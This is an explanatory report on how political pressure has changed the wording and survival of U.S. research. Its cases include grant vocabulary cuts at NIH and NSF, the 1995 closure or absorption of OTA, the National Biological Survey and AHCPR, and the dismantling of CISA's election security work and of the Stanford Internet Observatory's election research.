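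Recent edits to grant proposals also vary in how much they affect the research. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reports that an NIH program officer removed "climate change" from a proposal about hotter weather and kidney disease. The phrase was only background, and the study was unaffected. Illinois state climatologist Trent Ford told Grist that NSF liked his team's proposal on Midwestern farming but wanted a line about reaching a diverse group of farmers changed to "all American farmers". That edit could affect whom the team interviews.

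NIH (2025) reminded grant recipients that renegotiated aims, titles and abstracts are terms of the award. A researcher who accepts a narrower aim on paper may have to carry out the narrower study.

### Counts of removed words

Word counts don't rely on memory, but they can't show on their own whether researchers reworded their work or stopped it. NPR's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017) found a sharp drop that year in NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary. University of Maine's *Mashable quotes Gill in report on use of 'climate change'* reports the drop as 40% from 2016. NPR also found slight increases in "extreme weather" and "environmental change", which suggests that some scientists were substituting terms.

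The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, disputed this reading. It noted that the number of grants using "climate change" had already fallen under President Obama, from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016, and that the alternative terms also became less common in 2017. The earlier decline is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to Trump, though a 34% fall over seven years is much slower than a 40% fall in one year.

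Use of the phrase later recovered and then fell further. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that used it in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a decline of 83% (Grist's article says 77%). NIH and NSF made roughly 25% fewer new awards than usual in 2025, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, so that slowdown explains only a small part of the fall. Grist attributes the decline partly to NSF approving fewer climate grants and partly to self-censorship.

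Words about diversity, equity and inclusion have also become less common in grants. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of 17,701 NIH grants. In the 1,967 grants that the researchers could compare across both years, such words disappeared from the abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, found that researchers had changed the titles of more than 700 multiyear grants, mostly to remove words like "equity" and "disparities", according to STAT's *Banned words, genericized brands, and organ donation opt-out policies* (2025).

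Unlike the researchers in 2003, many of these grant holders were following instructions. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) quotes March 2025 guidance in which NIH told staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that did not support DEI activities. Officials deny that NIH has a list of banned words, but a program director told Government Executive in 2026 that staff must certify whether a text analysis tool has flagged a document. The government has also told researchers to drop the term "AI safety". The recent counts therefore include changes made under instruction as well as self-censorship.

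To see whether the research itself had changed, Xie and colleagues also had reviewers compare the old and new summaries of 70 NIH projects whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. In 49 of them, the edit had changed a stated aim or another part of the study concerning that population, and in 20 it had changed only the wording. There is less evidence about what the researchers then did. Among linked clinical trials that had named the population in their entry criteria, 7 of 45 stopped doing so when the grant summary dropped the name, compared with 5 of 105 when the summary stayed the same. These numbers are too small to rule out chance.

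Kempner had no comparison group, but a later study of economists did. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines working papers from before and after a list of flagged words became public in early 2025. It compares papers from universities that rely heavily on federal research money with papers from other American universities. The share using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the heavily reliant universities. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned those topics, so some economists probably changed their subject as well as their vocabulary.

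The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests self-censorship rather than canceled grants. But the effect is modest, and it shrank to 1.2 points and was not statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them only by their own university.

Researchers also censor themselves for reasons other than government pressure. In the survey *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, professors who were more conservative reported more self-censorship on every contested conclusion it covered. Some professors also wanted to discourage colleagues from studying those conclusions.

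### What disguised wording costs

Disguised wording can keep a study funded, and program officers who suggest such wording may be trying to help. Ford said that proposals obviously about climate change get through as long as they avoid the phrase. But disguised wording can also make studies harder to find, since a search for "sex workers" won't find a study of "women at risk". Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, warned NPR that researchers who lose their shared vocabulary also lose the community that forms around it.

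The new terms can outlast the government that prompted them. Austin Becker, who studies ports and storms at the University of Rhode Island, began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during Trump's first term and never switched back. Of 200 NIH projects that dropped a population's name in 2025, only three had restored it in records available by the end of September 2026.

Disguising a grant's subject also distorts official spending figures. NIH uses software to sort grants, based on their text, into the spending categories it reports to Congress. Xie and colleagues found that 99.4% of continuing minority health projects with unchanged summaries stayed in the minority health category. Among those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, 15.7% stayed, though the projects were still funded.

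NIH's published total for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in a year. In the large subset of grants that Xie and colleagues analyzed, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that had lost both the name and the category. Readers who see only the total can't tell that part from a real cut. Kempner had the same problem after 2003, when missing keywords made it hard to check whether funding for sexuality research had dropped.

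Renaming research also makes it harder to defend. A member of Congress who wants to protect HIV prevention research must be able to identify the grants that fund it. Critics can also fairly object that scientists are hiding from taxpayers what their money funds. The nonprofit DeepAudit found that the share of NSF awards with DEI terms fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. DeepAudit's technology director suspects that some applicants have changed only their wording, and he plans to trace scientists who used to receive DEI-related funding.

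Readers had learned little about the research from some of the removed language. The share of new NIH awards containing terms that the agency now screens for rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Much of the increase occurred among the same investigators, which suggests that people changed how they wrote proposals as well as what they studied. A scientist at the Agriculture Department told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil carried a climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. The next administration eliminated the project because of the label.

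Rewording offers little protection when officials object to the people a study is about. Of the NIH awards active in early 2025 that mentioned sexual and gender minorities, 47% were terminated at some point, compared with 5% of all awards. The number of flagged words in the grants explained little of that difference. By March 2026, about three-quarters of the terminated awards may have regained their funding.

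## Three technical agencies in the Congress of 1995

Agencies, like individual researchers, can give up work that attracts political attacks, and in the 1990s the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) survived partly by doing so. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink the government. Over the next two years they closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), moved the National Biological Survey into an older agency, and cut the budget of AHCPR, which then stopped writing guidelines for doctors.

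| | OTA | National Biological Survey | AHCPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Studying new technologies for Congress | Studying wildlife, plants and habitats for the Interior Department | Studying which medical care works and writing clinical guidelines |
| Legal basis | 1972 statute | 1993 order by the interior secretary | 1989 statute |
| Budget, fiscal 1995 | $22 million | About $160 million | About $160 million |
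| Budget, fiscal 1996 | $3.6 million, to close down | $137 million | About $125 million |
| Staff | At most 143 employees, plus contractors | Almost 1,600 at the merger | A few hundred |
| Work that ended | About 50 reports a year | New surveys of private land without the owner's written consent | Clinical guidelines |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA so that it would not have to rely on the president's experts when it voted on weapons, energy or medicine. The office produced about 750 reports and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. OTA's reports set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

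Critics called the office partisan from early on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the office, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to stay out of partisan fights.

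In 1984 OTA published a paper skeptical of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and it refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by Gibbons commended it, so the dispute was partly about method. But in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, dismissed the whole office as no longer objective.

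In the 1995 debate, opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mostly criticized it for duplication and delay. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House spending bill, said that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same work, though he conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals". Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that its studies came out after Congress had already legislated. Studies normally took 18 months to two years, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995). OTA's director admitted that some were late, but said his staff gave committees interim findings when asked.

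Closing OTA saved little money. Its budget was about 1% of the Senate's $2.2 billion bill for the legislative branch. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than OTA cost. But Republican leaders had a political reason to cut Congress's own staff first, since they were about to ask other agencies to accept cuts.

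OTA's closure is therefore a weaker example of partisan relabeling than the plan to break up NCAR, though the old accusation of bias may still have influenced votes. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called that accusation the main reason Republicans opposed reviving the office. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, which gave Republicans some reason to suspect that the office served the majority.

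Several Republicans tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment. Amo Houghton of New York proposed cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. In June the House rejected that plan 214 to 213, and Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two of their members who were still trying to vote. House leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the House passed the plan the next day, 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

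The Senate appropriations committee objected that merging OTA with the Congressional Research Service would substantially harm the Service, because the two worked so differently. Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens joined Democrats in proposing another way to preserve OTA's functions, but AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) reports that they lost, 54 to 45. House and Senate negotiators agreed on July 27 to close the office. Its staff rushed out 60 to 65 reports that year, some as photocopies, and had to abandon others, including one on protecting against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

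### The National Biological Survey

Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt set up the National Biological Survey in 1993 by combining biologists from the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and other bureaus of his department. According to a US Geological Survey (USGS) timeline, the new agency was meant to provide early warning of habitats in trouble and to separate research from regulation. Babbitt hoped to find declining species early enough to avoid bitter disputes over the Endangered Species Act.

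Many landowners feared that the survey would cause more of those disputes. The act can restrict logging, building or farming where a protected species lives, so landowners had little to gain if a biologist found one on their property. Property rights groups also disliked a plan to use volunteers, whom they expected to be environmental activists. In October 1993, when Democrats still held the House, members amended a bill authorizing the agency to require landowners' written permission and bar the use of volunteers. The Senate never passed the bill, so the agency had no statute of its own when Republicans took over Congress, and many of them wanted to abolish it.

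The survey was easy to portray as a Democratic project because Babbitt was a former Democratic governor who had led the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. The agency, by then renamed the National Biological Service, answered in a 1995 account of its work that it did not regulate land or "adopt advocacy positions". That was a fair description, but it didn't address the landowners' main fear, that regulators would use the biologists' findings.

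Babbitt had dropped the word "Survey" from the agency's name that January, but the change did not save the agency. In April 1996 Congress gave the Geological Survey $137 million for biological research, about 15% less than the separate agency had received, and barred it from doing new surveys on private property without the owner's written permission. This restriction gave landowners most of what they had asked for in 1993.

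Almost 1,600 employees joined the Geological Survey on October 1, 1996, according to Fenn's *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*. LTER, a network of ecological research sites, reported in a notice that work would continue at 16 science centers and at small research units on campuses in most states. The Geological Survey was a suitable host because it had studied minerals and water since 1879 and did not enforce environmental law.

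### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

AHCPR began as a bipartisan project. The health policy researcher Bradford Gray recounts that it emerged from budget negotiations in 1989, under the first President Bush. Studies had shown that doctors in different parts of the country treated the same condition very differently, which suggested that some patients were getting care they didn't need. The agency paid for research on which treatments worked and convened panels of outside experts to turn the evidence into guidelines. It issued 19 guidelines, on subjects from bedsores to unstable angina.

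The guideline on acute low back pain appeared in December 1994. It covered roughly the first three months of pain, when most people recover without an operation, and advised against spinal fusion for most of these patients. Newspapers later summarized it more broadly, as a finding that most back surgery was unnecessary.

Back surgeons had professional and financial reasons to object to the guideline. Neil Kahanovitz, a surgeon in Virginia, founded a group that lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding. A manufacturer of screws used in fusion operations sued over the guideline and lost. The surgeons' campaign came just after President Clinton's plan for national health insurance collapsed. The agency was identified with that plan and had few defenders left in Congress, according to Health Policy Exchange (2013). The guideline had no partisan content, so the surgeons probably would have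 fought it under any government, but the association with Clinton made their campaign more dangerous to the agency.

House Republicans proposed eliminating AHCPR, while hospital and medical associations defended it. Congress eventually cut its budget by about a fifth. An agency spokeswoman told Managed Care (1999) that "we were cut in half", but the total budget did not fall that far.

AHCPR ended the guideline program in 1996. It began paying university and private centers to review the evidence on treatments, and it set up an online clearinghouse for guidelines that other organizations had written. This preserved much of the research but not the government's recommendations. A review can report how patients fared after spinal fusion, but a medical society or insurer still has to tell doctors when not to operate, and surgeons' societies may be reluctant to do so.

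It is hard to say how much patients lost. GAO told Congress in 1995 that primary care doctors were not widely using the earliest guidelines, and that the agency knew of complaints about their timeliness and presentation. The back pain guideline had more influence on insurance. In 1996 AHCPR listed seven states that had used it or were using it to develop their own rules on treating injured workers. Kentucky required insurers handling injured workers' claims to apply a state standard that closely followed the guideline.

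In 1999 Congress renewed AHCPR's mandate with overwhelming support, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). The Senate sponsor was Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican and heart surgeon. The law renamed the agency the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy", much as governments later renamed their AI institutes. The agency had given up its guidelines in 1996, and by 1999 its budget was already above its 1995 level.

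### Why the outcomes differed

OTA's main weakness was that it had few beneficiaries inside or outside Congress. Only its board, its director and committee leaders could start a study, so most members never had a reason to deal with it. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports a new office, argues that OTA closed for lack of demand. Gibbons made a similar point in 1995: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Although 220 representatives and 45 senators voted to keep some version of OTA, few cared enough to make their vote on the larger spending bill depend on it. AHCPR and the biological survey, by contrast, had grantees, laboratories and campus units across the country whose staff could call their own representatives.

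Having another agency to move into also mattered, but it was not enough to save OTA. The House voted to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service, and the Senate committee refused to burden that organization with it. The biologists had an easier move because they stayed in the Interior Department and many kept working in the same laboratories.

AHCPR and the biological survey could each give up the activity that had provoked the strongest opposition and keep most of their research. OTA had no equivalent concession to make, because its critics objected to its slowness and to its existence as a separate office. Houghton's offer to cut its budget by about a third didn't satisfy them.

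The agencies also belonged to different branches of government, a difference unrelated to their conduct. AHCPR and the biological survey were in the executive branch, and President Clinton was willing to veto spending bills that cut his departments too deeply. The April 1996 law that funded both came after vetoes and two government shutdowns. OTA belonged to Congress, and AIP predicted in July 1995 that Clinton would probably not fight Congress over how it ran its own affairs. He vetoed the first bill to close OTA, but only because Congress had not finished the other spending bills, and he later signed a replacement.

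Three agencies are too few to determine how much each of these differences contributed. Chance also played a part. If five senators had switched sides in July, both chambers would have voted to keep OTA's functions, and historians might now cite OTA as a case of successful absorption. Dropping a disputed product has a mixed record elsewhere too, as the CDC's retreat from gun research after 1996 showed.

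### Technology assessment after 1995

Although Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, the law did not protect the office once funding stopped. Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board, but it has not done so in 31 years.

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, led the early attempts at revival. His 2001 bill had 87 cosponsors from both parties but never got a hearing, according to AIP. A later amendment would have given the office $2.5 million. The House defeated it, 248 to 164, with 217 Republicans against and 155 Democrats in favor, as io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* reported. Only nine supporters were not Democrats, so reviving OTA had become more partisan than saving it had been. In 2019 a Democratic House approved $6 million, but the final law left the money out.

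The latest bill, introduced on October 29, 2026, would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) names four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, as the bill's leaders. According to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026), the bill tries to correct OTA's best-known fault, slowness, by requiring answers to questions within two weeks, but it specifies no funding. Congress had about two months left to pass the bill when it was introduced.

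Meanwhile, GAO took over part of the work. Congress had it try one assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and funded more over the following years. In 2019 GAO combined its specialists into a science and technology team of 49 and planned to expand it to as many as 140. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and that it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024.

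That is about five full assessments a year. OTA released around 50 reports a year, though that count includes background papers and other shorter documents. Congress did recover capacity through GAO, but slowly, as GAO's dedicated team came 24 years after OTA closed. In 2019, a National Academy of Public Administration panel recommended that Congress keep building up GAO and add a small advisory office. The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had long declined to revive it.

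Members of both parties use GAO's audits, so it has a much broader constituency than OTA did. But cuts to GAO can also affect its small technology assessment team. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, from CSRL, a group that wants OTA back, describes a proposed budget cut that put an estimated 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could have eliminated technology assessment. Congress did not make that cut. GAO's request for fiscal 2027 implies that it received about $812 million in 2026. GAO would still have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024, but it lists emerging science and technology among its five priorities.

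### Biological research inside the Geological Survey

The biologists' work has lasted for three decades inside the Geological Survey, which reorganized it as the Ecosystems Mission Area in 2010, but some of it fared badly. PEER's *Vast Federal Biological Collections at Risk*, a complaint from an advocacy group for public employees, says that the merger "never quite took" and that the survey allowed decades of specimens to be destroyed, lost or given away. The group was arguing a case against the agency, but absorption could plausibly lead to this kind of loss. Managers trained in geology may not give much priority to jars of preserved fish, which, like a missed survey, cannot be replaced.

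After the Geological Survey absorbed the biologists, their mission area still had its own line in the budget, so the Trump administration could propose eliminating it for fiscal 2026 while keeping the rest of the Survey. Trent (2025), in *Mass layoffs can move forward, with devastating impacts for conservation and science*, reported that planned cuts could end the federal bird banding program and federal bee research. Congress did not accept the proposal to eliminate the mission area.

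### The health agency since 2025

AHRQ's compromise with Congress lasted more than 25 years. The clearinghouse for other organizations' guidelines closed in 2018 for lack of money, but the agency kept funding research on hospital infections, medical errors and the quality of care. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave it $345 million, more than twice its 1995 budget, not adjusted for inflation.

AHRQ has nevertheless almost stopped funding research. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency with another office, then laid off the employees who administered the agency's grants. About 75% of the staff have since left or lost their jobs, according to *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026). By late July 2026 AHRQ had spent less than $15 million of that year's money on grants and had not issued a new grant in over a year.

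On July 15, 2026, the agency also began canceling grants it had already awarded. *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026), by AcademyHealth, an association of health services researchers, reports at least 150 terminations. Many of the grants supported junior researchers, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026), so the effects on recruitment may last longer than the cuts.

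Partisan labeling only partly explains the cuts at AHRQ. Health policy experts Aaron Carroll and David Atkins argue that Republican leaders once treated unequal care as a basic problem of quality but that the subject has recently become partisan (Mole, 2026, *“Sabotage”: Experts, Lawmakers Blast RFK Jr. For Destroying Healthcare Research*). However, much of AHRQ's work concerned patient safety, which neither party opposes, and the administration was cutting staff across the whole department. The agency had removed the surgeons' main grievance by giving up guidelines in 1996, but that could not protect it from those cuts.

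Congress's auditor, GAO, has since found that the administration broke the law by withholding AHRQ's 2025 grant money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold appropriated money only in limited circumstances and after notifying Congress. According to GAO's October 2026 decision, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the department had sent no such notice. GAO acknowledged that the agency had wide discretion over which grants to fund, but said it had none over whether to spend the money. GAO rejected the explanation that this was an ordinary delay, since the withholding followed the layoffs of the staff who handled grants. The decision did not release any money, and litigation over the delayed grants was still under way.

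## Research on election security and online misinformation

AHCPR kept most of its research by giving up the guidelines that surgeons objected to. A similar concession did not protect the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states secure their elections. Before the 2022 elections, CISA stopped one of its most disputed activities, forwarding social media posts to the companies that hosted them. In 2025 the Trump administration halted CISA's election work, including network tests unrelated to social media.

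### What the work involved

States and thousands of local offices run American elections, and many local offices are too small to employ a security specialist. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the outgoing Obama administration designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which made the federal government responsible for helping to protect them. CISA placed election advisers in ten regional offices, ran emergency drills, tested election systems' defenses and warned officials about threats, according to the television station KQ2. In 2023 and 2024 it carried out over 700 cybersecurity and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments, according to a 2026 letter from Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee. It also funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a nonprofit service through which election offices share warnings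 about attacks.

Other researchers studied what people said about voting. The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 to examine how people abuse social media. In 2020 it joined the University of Washington and two other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership, which looked for false claims about the election as they spread.

Suppose someone posted that Pennsylvanians could vote by text message. A county clerk who saw the post could report it to EI-ISAC, which passed such reports to CISA and the Election Integrity Partnership. CISA forwarded them to the platform. The partnership's analysts, many of them students, checked the claim, traced how it was spreading and could send the platform their own report. The platform then decided under its own rules whether to remove the post, label it or leave it up.

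By the partnership's own count, platforms acted on about 35% of the links it reported, mostly by adding labels, including 13% that they removed. Nearly three-quarters of its cases involved claims that cast doubt on the election's legitimacy, such as allegations of fraud, rather than false instructions for voting. Unlike a wrong polling date, which anyone can check, an allegation of fraud is a political argument as well as a factual claim, and in 2020 one of the candidates was making many such allegations.

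### How the work lost Republican support

Republicans helped build the federal election security system. Trump signed the 2018 law that created CISA. In a letter, the office of Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, credited Senate Republicans with leading the effort to fund election security from fiscal 2018 and said that all 50 states took part in CISA's programs (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Federal work against foreign influence on elections also began in Trump's first term, according to NPR (2025).

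That agreement ended with the 2020 election. CISA ran a "Rumor Control" website that rebutted false claims about the vote, and it joined state officials and equipment makers in calling the election the most secure in American history. Trump then fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, whom he had appointed. According to ProPublica, CISA specialists met with Attorney General William Barr that December and explained why early results in Antrim County, Michigan, had credited Republican votes to Democrats. A clerk had made a mistake when updating the machines, and a hand count soon confirmed there was no fraud.

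The word "censorship" had entered the dispute earlier that year, when a platform attached a fact check to Trump's post about mail-in voting. He responded with an executive order against "selective censorship". In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts how Trump's allies in Congress later shifted their attention from the platforms to the researchers who studied them. In January 2025, Trump signed another order, which described the Biden administration's work against misinformation as a way of suppressing speech. His commerce secretary also complained of censorship when renaming the government's AI testing center that June.

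### The critics' case and the courts

Critics argue that federal officials got platforms to remove speech that the government could not legally ban. Most false political claims are lawful in the United States, and a company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can investigate or regulate it. In May 2024, in a case that the NRA brought, the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. In the critics' view, university researchers gave officials an indirect way to get lawful speech removed.

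Some evidence supports critics who say the government pressured platforms to remove posts. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire, and that the pressure was wrong. However, he was not describing CISA's election work or the Stanford researchers. CISA forwarded the disputed posts about the 2020 election while Trump was still president.

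Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty ordered many agencies to stop urging platforms to remove lawful speech. An appeals court narrowed his order by removing a ban on working with the Stanford group and its partners, because private researchers may have free speech rights of their own. The court also dropped CISA from the order, then added it back a few weeks later.

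In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out what remained of the injunction in *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that a particular official caused a platform to restrict a particular plaintiff's posts, or would probably do so again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had restricted some of the plaintiffs before the disputed contacts with officials began. The Court therefore did not decide whether officials had broken the law. The three dissenting justices, as quoted by the Louisiana Attorney General, saw "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

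By the time *Missouri v. Biden* ended, the Trump administration was the defendant. In March 2026 it agreed to a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, that bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content (Free Speech Center at MTSU, *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, 2026). The decree lasts ten years and covers only posts by the individual plaintiffs and by Missouri and Louisiana officials. The government admitted no wrongdoing (Particle News, *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*), but Eric Schmitt, who brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general and is now a Republican senator, presents the decree as a finding that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026).

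The settlement is weak evidence about what happened in 2020 or 2021, because the administration had already adopted the plaintiffs' view and had little reason to contest it. The terms, which are more informative, still allow agencies to contact platforms and call a post wrong, as long as they don't threaten anyone. Even the remedy a critic preferred therefore allowed CISA to tell a platform that nobody can vote by text message.

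### The Stanford Internet Observatory

In 2023 a House subcommittee led by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, subpoenaed Stanford on the theory that research by its Internet Observatory was censorship. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued the observatory and its researchers three times. Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries were still open in June 2024, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). The *Post* reported that they had cost the university millions of dollars in legal fees.

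Legal disputes over this research take money and time regardless of who wins. A university that receives a subpoena has to pay lawyers to search and review years of emails, and testifying takes researchers away from their work. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* less than two weeks after news broke that Stanford was winding down its Internet Observatory.

The observatory had only eight staff. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left in November 2023. Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, who left in June 2024. Another employee's contract expired that month, and managers told others to look for work elsewhere. Platformer also reported that the group would stop researching elections.

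Stanford disputed that it was closing the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory said in a statement that its child safety work, journal and yearly conference would continue under a faculty director, Jeff Hancock. Its founding grants were running out, so it might have shrunk even without the subpoenas. But a shortage of money alone wouldn't explain why Stanford kept the child safety research and dropped the election research. The University of Washington's center, which faced similar demands, kept studying election rumors in 2024, so the attacks did not make such research impossible everywhere.

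Jordan treated the news as a victory, posting "Free speech wins again!" (Jackson, *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, 2024). But the journalist Matt Taibbi, a prominent critic of the field, asked in *The Stanford Internet Observatory Closes* (2024) whether the win was illusory.

### The end of CISA's election work

In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security placed staff who worked on elections and disinformation on leave. Bridget Bean, acting director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), paused all election security activities pending a review. CISA finished the review that March but never published it. ProPublica found that the department eventually fired or transferred all of the roughly three dozen employees who specialized in elections. The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing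 and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) lost its federal funding in March 2025.

The administration also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence and dismantled the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence unit that had worked against Russian, Chinese and Iranian interference in the 2024 election. A spokesperson said the center was redundant and that other intelligence staff had taken over its work, but former officials told ProPublica that the work had largely stopped.

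Congress tried to restore CISA's election work by directing $39.61 million to the program, including EI-ISAC and an adviser in every region, in the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law. Like other report language, that statement does not bind the agency. On September 2, 2026, four weeks before the fiscal year ended, Senator Padilla, a California Democrat, complained in a letter that EI-ISAC still had not received its money (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026). The center had survived by charging for membership, which excludes the small offices that most need help.

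### Whether CISA could have kept the technical work apart

The five activities that critics grouped together had different relationships to speech.

| Activity | Main objection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's tests of election networks and buildings | Few objections to the tests themselves | Much reduced; some states pay private firms |
| EI-ISAC's warnings between election offices | It relayed reports of false posts in 2020 | No federal money restored by September; paid membership |
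| CISA's public rebuttals of false claims | They contradicted Trump about 2020 | Specialists fired or transferred |
| CISA's forwarding of posts to platforms | Pressure on lawful speech | Stopped before the 2022 elections |
| University research on how false claims spread | It helped platforms restrict speech | Stanford ended its election research; NSF canceled grants |

CISA separated the forwarding of posts from its other work, which was possible because testing a county's voter registration system for vulnerabilities doesn't require knowing what anyone posted online. The Election Integrity Partnership could also have studied false claims without reporting them, or reported only false dates, places and methods of voting. Either choice would have left it with much less to justify.

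Public statements about whether the voting machines worked were harder to give up, because an agency that tests voting systems is of little use in a disputed election if it can't tell the public when they have worked. CISA's specialists were doing technical work when they explained the clerk's error in Antrim County, but their explanation contradicted the president.

This may be why CISA's concession failed where AHCPR's succeeded. AHCPR could satisfy the back surgeons by ending its guidelines, but no program change would have satisfied CISA's most powerful critic, who wanted a different answer about the 2020 election. CISA also made its concession late, after the partisan label was already established. A government concerned only about pressure on platforms could have banned contact with them and kept the network tests.

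### CISA's other security work

Elections were a small part of CISA's job. The agency also protects federal networks and helps companies that run power grids, pipelines and hospitals defend against hackers. More than a third of its workforce left in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). That was about 1,000 people, so the three dozen election specialists would have made up less than 4% of the loss even if all of them had left.

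CISA lost its initiative against ransomware, software criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, and its efforts to promote secure software, according to TechCrunch's *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts*. It also lost its red team, the specialists who attack a network with permission to find its weak points. The president proposed cutting another $707 million for fiscal 2027, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026). The election program that Congress funded for 2026 would account for less than 6% of that cut.

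The disputed election work probably contributed to these losses. A department spokesperson told ProPublica that the changes at CISA were a response to "a ballooning budget concealing a dangerous departure from its statutory mission", including "electioneering". Feiner, a reporter for The Verge, notes that Republicans are especially hostile to CISA because of its role in 2020. CISA also lost a third of its staff, compared with 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce and 24% for the CDC.

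Cybersecurity specialists can earn more in private companies, so a resignation offer would draw more staff from CISA than from most agencies. The Department of Homeland Security also moved some CISA employees to immigration enforcement, which was a priority regardless of CISA's election work. No published records show how many of the 1,000 jobs CISA would have kept if it had never worked on elections.

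### Canceled grants

On April 18, 2025, NSF canceled active grants and announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans (Nextgov/FCW, *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025). The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, counted 402 canceled grants worth $233 million. A spreadsheet that Nextgov/FCW obtained listed around 430, worth about $328 million.

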